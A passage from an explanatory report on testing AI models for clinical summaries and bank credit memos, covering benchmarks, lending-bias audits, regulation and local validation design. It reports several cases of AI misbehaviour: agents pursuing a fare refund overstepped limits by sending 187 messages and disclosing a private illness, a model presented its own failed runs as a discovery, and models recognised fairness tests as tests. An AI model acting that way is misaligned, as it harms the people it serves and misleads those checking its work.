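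GDPval also gives the model only the information it needs. On another benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison, where the model got much more material than necessary, the top score was 30%. The two tests differ in other ways, including how they are scored, but a borrower's file looks more like the material in the second. The type of document can matter too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professionals on 45% of spreadsheet tasks but only 14% of plain-text ones.

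Epoch AI has also tried models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would judge a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard for employees. Around the same time, OpenAI was advertising GPT-6.2 Astra under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

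None of Epoch's tasks was financial, so the 65% can't be applied to credit memos, but one of the mistakes is relevant to them. Astra ran an experiment with a limit set too low, so that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. The same mistake in a credit memo would be to present a missing page of the accounts as a finding about the borrower. Hong and colleagues also saw enough improvement to drop a simple chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt.

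GDPx, a harder test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including finance and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. These scores are low partly because finance tasks normally get full marks or nothing, and because the models' safeguards block some work in other fields. The test has 206 tasks, an average of about 19 per field. A finance score based on so few tasks could be off by more than 20 points.

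### Customers and payments

A bank that wants a model to talk to customers can look at Financial Coaching Bench, another Vals AI test. Models advise a simulated client in 256 situations, from a debt collector's letter to a first bank account, and graders follow a checklist written by practitioners. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.2% and that the top twelve models were within 2.4 points of each other. The default models in ChatGPT and Google's free products ranked 25th to 28th out of 28. About 95% of the failures were advice that the model omitted or gave only in part, much like the omissions in the NOHARM study. A bank should therefore check its chatbot's answers for omissions, such as a deadline for disputing a debt, as well as for false statements.

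There is even less evidence on how models behave when they can take actions. Vals AI asked six assistants to recover a £350 train fare after the deadline for claims had passed. The researchers intercepted the outgoing messages and simulated the replies. Grok sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to a member of parliament's office. Claude Fable told five organisations about a private illness in the family. Each assistant attempted this one errand only once, so the results can't be used to rank them, but a model that can make payments for a bank could be similarly persistent. A good score on reading accounts is not a reason to let a model make payments.

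### Unequal treatment in lending

A model can read accounts accurately and still favour some applicants. Researchers test for this by submitting the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group or something that suggests it. The applicant's finances stay the same, so they can't explain a different decision.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 such pairs. The model approves both versions in 620 and denies both in 300. It denies only the minority applicant in 60 pairs and only the white applicant in 20. The denial rates are therefore 36% for minority applicants and 32% for white applicants, and the whole gap comes from the 80 pairs with different decisions. If the model had no preference, those 80 would split about 40 to 40, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A split of 60 to 20 is more than four standard deviations from that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Several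 of these studies could use McNemar's test, which is based on this idea, and one does.

The best-known early experiment came from Lehigh University in 2024. Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records, varied the stated race and the credit score, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. They found racial disparities in its decisions. In a later study that also stated the applicant's race, Cook and Kazinnik found gaps larger than those in historical lending.

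Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, but they might supply an address. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) therefore took 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and paired each with a copy set in a mostly white area of the same city region with a similar average income. The models received the area's relative income and its percentage of minority residents.

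Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often than the white-area version. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the copies in white areas. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area one. A test that only counted approvals would have missed this difference, which is the most relevant result for our bank because our tool will write the reasoning and leave the decision to a person.

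Telling the models to be fair, or to ignore the neighbourhood, did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. However, all four models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than frontier models. A bank can also leave the minority percentage out of its prompt, although the address would remain. The pairs were not quite identical either, since the two areas' relative incomes could differ slightly.

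Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They changed the applicant's name to suggest a race and gender, and asked the models to rate applications, approve or reject them, or rank four at a time. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between groups in lending, hiring or medical triage. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, so a bank that asks a model to rank applications should randomize their order.

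This study can't establish that newer models have solved the problem. It used only 12 invented credit files, and a name is a weaker hint than a neighbourhood's racial makeup. Its test of lending rankings was too insensitive to rule out an effect as large as the one an earlier study found in charitable aid. When asked an open question about what the obvious versions of the request were for, the models also identified them as tests of fairness 89% of the time. Nobody appears to have run the neighbourhood test on these larger models, or the name test on the small ones, so we can't tell whether the newer models are better or the test was easier.

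Changing one detail can also make an application unrealistic. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that postcodes, jobs and education are linked to race and gender, so few real people may match an application in which only the race was changed. Comparing real applicants from different groups who have similar finances is more realistic, but they may differ in ways the researcher didn't match. A bank with enough applications can do both before it calculates approval rates for its own customers.

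### Results from banks and insurers

Banks that already use these tools are another possible source of evidence. BMO's account of its credit drafting tool is among the clearest, but BMO is the only source for it, and it gives a target for saving time but no error rate. Insurers don't seem to have published an error rate or a controlled comparison for a frontier model either. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that 38% of US mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and that 63% of those lenders relied on products from other companies. Lenders that relied on these products presumably got much of their information about accuracy from the sellers.

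*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), which is based on an audit of a fintech company, shows that independent work inside a lender is possible. A bank could ask its supplier whether anyone has done a similar audit of the product on offer.

Medicine has much better evidence of performance than finance. The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without an AI tool, but no comparable trial of a frontier model in lending seems to be public. Finance benchmarks mostly measure whether an answer is right, and banks mostly report time saved. It is harder to find out whether using a model leads to better loans. A hospital knows within a month or so whether a patient has come back, but a loan may take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

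That doesn't justify the lack of trials of credit memos, though. A bank could randomly choose which memos its analysts draft with the tool, then have credit officers count the errors without knowing which memos those were. The trial would take weeks rather than years. NYU Langone researchers did something similar with discharge summaries.

Banks do test their models, because supervisors expect it in their guidance on model risk, but they have reasons to keep the results private. Borrowers' files are confidential, a good tool is an advantage over competitors, and a published gap between racial groups could lead to a lawsuit. Credit officers also generally don't advance their careers by publishing, as doctors at university hospitals do. The lack of published results therefore doesn't mean that nobody has tested a model, but it does prevent one bank from learning from another's tests. A bank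 can still ask the supplier to put it in touch with an existing customer, or to share a summary of that customer's tests under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who benefits from the benchmarks

Banks provide so little evidence that buyers rely heavily on companies like Vals AI. *About Vals* calls the company "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" and criticises developers who run their own benchmarks. This criticism is reasonable, since OpenAI created GDPval and competes on it. Vals AI keeps its test questions private and publishes unflattering results for large developers, such as Fable 5.2's 27th place out of 84 on the tax test.

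But it also has things to sell, including another 450 questions offered for licence on the June Finance Agent page. These have the same mix of topics and difficulty as the private test. A developer that licensed them would get very good practice material without seeing the real questions, and its model's score might rise more than the model's usefulness to a bank. The page doesn't name the buyers. A bank could also license the questions and try them on its finished product, which would be a better use of them.

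Partnerships raise a similar question. Vals AI runs an index that ranks web search tools for finance and legal research, with four search companies as partners. One of them, Keenable, ranked first when it joined the index. Vals AI tests every tool on the same private tasks under the same settings, and there is no sign that the partnership affected the result. For GDPx, 14 "data partners" helped SemiAnalysis make the tasks, and a buyer might ask whether those firms also sell training material to developers.

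The four questions about an outside tester's independence also apply here. For a benchmark company, the question about negative results is whether developers see their scores before publication and whether they can decline to be included.

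## Finding out what regulators require

Little evidence has been published, and for most of what our hospital and bank plan to do, no regulator has made the supplier prove its product works. None of the American, European or British rules covered here require anyone to test a general-purpose model, as such, for clinical or financial work. Whether testing is required depends on the product built on the model and on what its seller intends it for. The seller can usually run any required tests itself. The federal tests of frontier models are voluntary and mostly about hacking, so they don't make up for the missing requirements.

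### Source attributes and their removal

American hospitals generally buy federally certified health-record software because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the certification criteria. From January 2025, these required suppliers to show users 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool, such as a score that estimates which patients will be readmitted. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the attributes covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the supplier would maintain it. Suppliers also had to manage the tools' risks.

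The rule did not require an independent test. The attributes included whether anyone had validated the tool on outside data, and who, but a supplier with nothing to report could mark the information as unavailable. Even that would have been useful to a hospital, which could have asked the supplier why the information was missing.

The rule covered only some uses of general language models. It applied to technology that learns from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. A language model that recommends treatments fits that description. A model that drafts discharge summaries is a harder case, because a summary mostly restates what clinicians have already written. The full disclosure duty also applied only to tools provided by the supplier of the certified software. Epic, for example, had to disclose the attributes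 of an OpenAI model that it built into its records software to support decisions, but nobody had to disclose them when a doctor used ChatGPT in a browser.

On 26 October 2026, ONC released *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule known as HTI-5, which ends both the disclosure and the risk management duties. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from some provisions that follow on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. Before then, a hospital would do well to save a copy of whatever attributes its supplier still publishes.

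ONC's reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the health department expects savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole, but this figure doesn't show what the model cards cost.

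The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make electronic health record systems, broadly welcomed the rule. It was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations and had dropped or deferred proposals the association disliked. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*, reported that ONC stopped well short of the overhaul it had proposed in December 2025.

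Most commenters opposed removing the source attributes. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right, and it considerably weakens ONC's first reason. A purchasing committee needs to read a model card only before it signs and when the tool changes, so low use among clinicians isn't evidence that the committee ignored the card.

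Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what checking on suppliers can reveal. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Officials did not announce the demands, which became public through a public records lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. Reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. An insurer considering a similar tool would want to know this, although it isn't an error rate, since the system may have been meant to pass doubtful cases to people.

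Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. A large hospital group can probably get them, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and is also less able to run its own tests.

Since May 2025, the nondiscrimination rule that ONC pointed to has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. A hospital could comply without measuring how often a tool leaves out a drug.

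### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims for it is generally not a medical device, even if some doctors use it to think through a diagnosis. But a supplier that builds a diagnostic product on the same model and sells it to hospitals may well be making a medical device.

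Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic device.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as a patient's notes or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
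4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under its earlier guidance, software usually had to offer a list of options, and giving a single recommendation could make it a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as it meets the other conditions.

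| Use of a language model | Likely FDA status |
|---|---|
| Drafting a discharge summary from existing notes, for a doctor to check | Probably not a device |
| Suggesting treatments to a doctor, with the reasons and sources | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Warning of a patient's sudden decline, with no time to review the reasoning | Probably a device |
| Reading a scan | A device |
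| Telling patients what is wrong with them | Probably a device, because the exemption covers only professionals |

The fourth condition is the hardest for language models to meet. A product can display its sources, but the doctor also needs time to read them, and the residents in the NYU Langone study had only minutes for each case. An update could also move a summary tool up the table. If the supplier adds a feature that proposes new medication at discharge, the hospital should ask whether the product still qualifies for the exemption.

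If the software is a device, the maker usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it, although some low-risk devices are exempt from review. For most devices that are reviewed, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker can run the tests itself, and FDA staff then review the evidence. A maker can also agree on a plan with the FDA for certain later changes, which it can then make without a new application. Such a plan is more useful to a supplier that decides when to update its model than to one whose model changes whenever the developer chooses.

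### Voluntary schemes for hospitals

Our hospital's summary tool will probably fall outside the FDA's rules, so the closest thing to an outside standard may be voluntary guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals and technology companies. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, safety incident reporting, bias and staff training. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested a tool and keep monitoring its performance after they start using it. The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with a voluntary certification.

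URAC, another accreditor, launched an AI programme in the same month, with separate versions for companies that develop AI tools and for organisations that use them.

Under these schemes, an outside accreditor assesses the organisation rather than the performance of its AI tools. The accreditor can check that a hospital has a committee, a list of its AI tools and a procedure for approving new ones, but it does not normally check a tool's output by, for example, counting the errors in 200 discharge summaries. An accredited hospital could therefore still have a poor tool, though the procedure would give it a better chance of noticing. When a supplier advertises its accreditation, the hospital should ask whether the accreditor looked at this product's results or only at how the company works.

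### Validation and effective challenge in banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published detailed advice on testing models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7, set the standard for 15 years.

Validation meant checking that a model performed as expected for its business purpose. The bank would examine how the model was built, monitor it in use, and compare its output with real outcomes, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. Under the 2011 guidance, this work was to start before first use and be more thorough where the risk was higher. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or restrict it very tightly, until it had fixed them. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year and validate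 material changes. All this applied to models bought from suppliers too.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Suppose the head of lending wants the credit memo tool running by the end of the quarter, but a validator finds that it often misses broken covenants. The validator needs the right incentives, so her bonus should not depend on the launch. She needs the competence to recognise a broken covenant and to understand how language models fail. She also needs influence, because a bank can ignore even a good report from someone too junior to delay the launch.

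The 2011 guidance did call for independence, but within the bank. Validators were generally not to be people who had built the model, used it or had a stake in the result. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it critically. The model's own developer was considered an important source of information, but not an objective one, and was never to be the only source. A bank that applied this to a frontier model could not have relied on the model card.

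It is less clear that the guidance ever covered our bank's tool. It defined a model as something that turns input, which could be qualitative, into quantitative estimates. A default probability is a quantitative estimate, but a draft memo is text. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose over the years (Bowman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*). The guidance did call for a "rigorous control process" for more qualitative approaches, but did not explain what that would involve.

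In April 2026, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-13, replaced the 2011 guidance with a text shared with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI (AI that can take actions), which the agencies left out because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

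The new text is also less strict about the models it does cover. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, validation "generally" happens before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model before it is validated, with closer monitoring or limits on use. The quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' position in the organisation. Banks are no longer expected to review models every year. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model management.

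The Federal Reserve text addresses generative AI in one footnote, which leaves each bank's risk management to determine suitable controls. Our bank can therefore start using its memo tool without breaking any specific rule on validation. However, if the tool extracts figures that go into a traditional default model, the guidance still applies to that model, and the bank's checks should include the quality of the model's inputs.

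### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went into more detail on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The bulletin is titled *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), after the government's new name for AI. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use it to assess themselves. The framework gives examiners sixteen topics to consider, including testing, suppliers, cybersecurity and internal audit, and lets them judge how much each matters at a given bank. It applies only where the OCC is the supervisor, so a state bank supervised by the Federal Reserve has only the April footnote on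 generative AI.

The framework leaves almost all testing requirements open. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may all depend on how material the use is, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An examiner who finds that the people who built a tool also tested it has no fixed rule to apply, and has to base any objection on how material the use is.

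Morrison Foerster explains that, under the framework, some established principles of model risk management may still help, but a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its validation when it relies on a model that comes from a third party, changes continuously, or can give different answers to the same question. A bank may also assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may revisit its privacy controls when the model or provider changes. The word "may" leaves banks discretion, which our bank could reasonably read as a reason to test more often, since its supplier might change the model at any time, but another bank could read as permission to test less.

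On 11 September, the OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026). Bowman had called the existing guidance on suppliers vague. Banks should watch the final version because it could affect how much evidence they are expected to get from a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

Examiners are supposed to focus more on what could go wrong and how much the system can do by itself than on how sophisticated it is. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Our bank should classify its tool by how people use the memo, rather than assume the tool is low-risk because it only drafts. If a loan committee reads the memo and never opens the accounts, a covenant missing from the memo could lead to a bad loan.

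Under the framework, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. This suggestion is worth copying in any sector. A hospital follows it when it counts severe errors separately.

### The argument over flexibility

Regulators first cite the speed of change. Bowman argued that novel technology may need a different approach from traditional models, and that guidance should not stop smaller banks from getting tools their larger competitors already have. The American Bankers Association agreed, and its president thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

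American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, goes further and calls traditional validation before deployment nearly impossible for these tools, because suppliers update frontier models continuously and staff find unplanned uses for them. It also warns that a bank that spends months validating a defensive tool may be less safe in the meantime, because attackers can use AI to find holes in the bank's software without validating anything first.

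That argument is strong for cyber defence but weak for credit memos, where the bank loses little by waiting a few weeks. The claim that validation is nearly impossible also goes too far. A bank can test a fixed snapshot on its own files before anyone uses it and test again when the snapshot changes, though it can't assume that one validation will last. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that could not complete validation in advance could already document the gap and add other controls.

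Critics mostly accept that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models, but they object that the agencies put nothing in its place. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also an opinion article, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results. A bank may therefore find out what its examiner expects only during the examination. The article adds that the Government Accountability Office had found the 2011 guidance to be legally a rule. Patrick Harker was more hopeful in September, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

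The November framework addresses some of this criticism, since banks can now read the list of topics, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The critics are probably right that this uncertainty hurts careful banks most. A bank that validates its memo tool thoroughly spends money and time that a less careful competitor saves, and neither knows whether an examiner will notice the difference.

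Our bank's other legal duties have not changed. American lenders may not discriminate and must be able to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model drafted the memo. These laws apply to the outcome and don't require the bank to test a model before using it, but it would be hard to comply reliably without testing.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a test before use, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk. These include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The Act explicitly exempts fraud detection from the credit rule.

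Before such a system goes into service, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also document the system, make human oversight possible, and state its accuracy in the instructions. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the formal assessment itself, and no outside body has to check it. A bank that uses the system must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. That assessment covers who could be harmed and how rather than the system's accuracy.

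The provider is often the supplier, but if a bank uses a general-purpose system to score loan applicants, the Act treats the bank as the provider, with all the duties above. The developer of the underlying model would still have to give the bank only the more limited documentation described earlier.

Our bank's memos are about companies, so they generally fall outside this category. But a sole trader is an individual, and so is a director who guarantees a company's loan. The Act also exempts systems that only do preparatory work and don't pose a significant risk, unless they profile individuals. A memo that judges a guarantor's ability to repay could well count as profiling, so a bank should take legal advice before relying on the exemption.

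European rules for medical devices are stricter about independence. They already require clinical evidence before sale, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually also needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has designated to check manufacturers' evidence. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body, a weakness by the standards used earlier for outside testers, but the body can refuse a certificate. Medical AI that needs its approval is also high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital that builds a device for its own use can qualify for lighter rules. As in America, a tool that only summarises existing notes may not be a device.

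These AI Act duties are not yet in force. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission has also proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices, so a hospital should check whether the rules have changed before it plans around the 2028 date.

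### The British approach

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, has chosen to rely on existing rules for AI rather than write special ones. The main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for their areas. The FCA also runs a voluntary programme in which firms test AI in live use with its support. Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the FCA's "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026 and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

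Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to have their models independently validated. The validators can be the bank's own staff. The authority's definition covers models with qualitative output, so a credit memo tool at a large British bank could fall within its principles, whereas the American agencies have ruled out applying such principles to generative AI.

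The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers intended purpose when judging whether software is a medical device, much as the FDA does. A general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a product adapted for medical use probably is one. NHS England is stricter than the FDA on summaries. Its 2025 guidance on tools that write notes from recorded consultations treats a product that summarises with generative AI as likely to be a medical device. A discharge summary tool works from written notes, but a supplier would have trouble explaining why it should be classified differently.

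For devices in the lowest-risk class, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and registers it with the MHRA, without an outside check. Higher classes need assessment by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body. Before new health software goes live in the NHS in England, the supplier and the NHS organisation must also each identify how it could harm patients, record what they have done about it, and have a qualified clinician, who can be an employee, sign off the result. American hospitals have no such duty. The sign-off doesn't require a measured error rate, but it would be difficult to defend without one.

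### The duties compared

| Regime | Duty | Duty-holder | Independence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US certified health software | Disclose 31 attributes of predictive tools; no duty to test independently | Supplier of the certified software | None | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| US medical devices | Show safety and effectiveness, except for some low-risk devices | Manufacturer, usually the supplier | Manufacturer can run the tests; FDA reviews them | Before sale |
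| US nondiscrimination rule | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools | Hospital | None | Continuous, since May 2025 |
| Joint Commission, CHAI and URAC | Voluntary good practice | Hospital or supplier that takes part | Any accreditor reviews mainly the organisation | When the organisation chooses |
| US banks, traditional models | Validate, as good practice without enforceable standards | Bank | Objective reviewers, who can be staff | Generally before first use |
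| US banks, generative AI | No specific duty to test; general duty to operate safely and soundly | Bank | Bank decides, and examiners may question it | No fixed point |
| EU, credit scoring of individuals | Test against preset measures; assess effects on rights | Provider tests; bank assesses rights | Provider can assess itself | Before use, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU medical devices | Provide clinical evidence now; meet AI Act duties later | Manufacturer | Notified body for most decision software | Before sale; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
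| UK finance | No AI-specific test; validation expected at banks with their own capital models | Bank | Validators independent of the model's builders, who can be staff | Validation expected since May 2024 |
| UK healthcare | Meet device rules; in the English NHS, also assess clinical risks | Manufacturer; supplier and NHS organisation | Self-declaration for the lowest class, approved body above it | Before sale and before going live |

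## Testing the model on the institution's own cases

Regulators leave most testing to hospitals, banks and their suppliers. A well-documented case from before language models shows how much a supplier's own figures can miss. In 2018 the health-record company Epic released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals started using it. It was a fairly simple statistical model, but it came built into the record software, as our hospital's summary tool will.

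Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, then tested the model on 38,455 of their own hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only about 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

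Epic's results differed from the University of Michigan's because the two tested the model differently, not because Epic miscalculated. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Their test is the relevant one for a hospital, which wants a warning before its doctors notice the problem. In a later study, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before treatment or tests.

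*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results elsewhere ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, so Michigan's figure was a poor guide for other hospitals too. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The four systems got 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86 held up this time.

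Even so, the hospitals needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### How many hospitals test their tools

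Local testing has become more common since then. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. It covers predictive AI, which produces risk scores and classifications like Epic's. These are the shares of hospitals using such tools that evaluated all or most of them:

| Type of evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
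|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked about evaluation on the hospital's own data but not how thorough the evaluation was, so a hospital that looked at 20 patients could give the same answer as one that looked at 20,000. About half of the hospitals responded, usually through someone responsible for IT. Of those using predictive AI, 15% didn't know whether anyone had checked its accuracy.

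Much less is known about how hospitals test tools that write text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) measured adoption but not testing in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients. Two thirds of the hospitals with a summary tool got it solely from their record supplier.

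A smaller survey by KLAS Research and the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC (2026) found that 92% of health systems evaluate other companies' AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to small pilots and informal checks, and only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests. The survey had just over two dozen respondents, so these percentages are rough. No comparable survey of banks appears to be public.

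### Designing the test

Our hospital should first write down what the tool must do and which errors count as severe. For discharge summaries, the list might include a stopped drug listed as current, a missing allergy, and a suspicious scan with no follow-up arranged. The bank's list might include a broken covenant missing from the memo or a debt figure wrong enough to change the decision. It helps to have two experts try the list on 20 old documents, because they will probably disagree about some errors and can then tighten the definitions.

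The next step is to choose cases. A random sample of recent discharges gives an estimate of the everyday error rate. The sample should include awkward cases, such as patients without a finished doctor's letter, who made up most of the discharges in the Groningen study. Graders can compare the drafts for these patients with the patient record. If the tool fails to produce a draft, that also counts as a result.

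A random sample will contain few rare cases, so the hospital needs a second, deliberately difficult set. It could include very long stays, patients who moved between wards, and records in which a later note corrects an earlier plan. The hospital should report the results from this set separately, since the model's error rate on it will be higher than in normal use.

The model must not have seen the answers to the test cases. Hospital records are usually private, but the supplier may have used some of them to adjust its prompt, so the hospital should not share the test cases with the supplier. The test itself can also leak the answer if it gives the model the complete record, including the doctor's final letter, because the model can copy the letter. The record should stop at the point where the tool would normally write its draft. Epic's first sepsis model had a related fault because its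 inputs included antibiotic orders, which often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection.

Public information can distort the bank's test. The training data of a model trained last year may include news that a listed company went bankrupt, which could make the model's memo on the company's older accounts look more perceptive than it is. Private borrowers and recent accounts make better test cases.

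The hospital should set the pass mark in writing before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the people who want the tool will be tempted to explain away each failure. The hospital can limit the number of severe errors and also require the drafts to be at least as good as doctors' own summaries, which contain severe errors too.

Experts then grade AI drafts and doctors' summaries, mixed together and in the same layout, without knowing who wrote which. Ideally two people grade each one and a third settles disagreements. Graders may still recognize the author from the style, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess who wrote each one, because the grading wasn't really blind if they are usually right.

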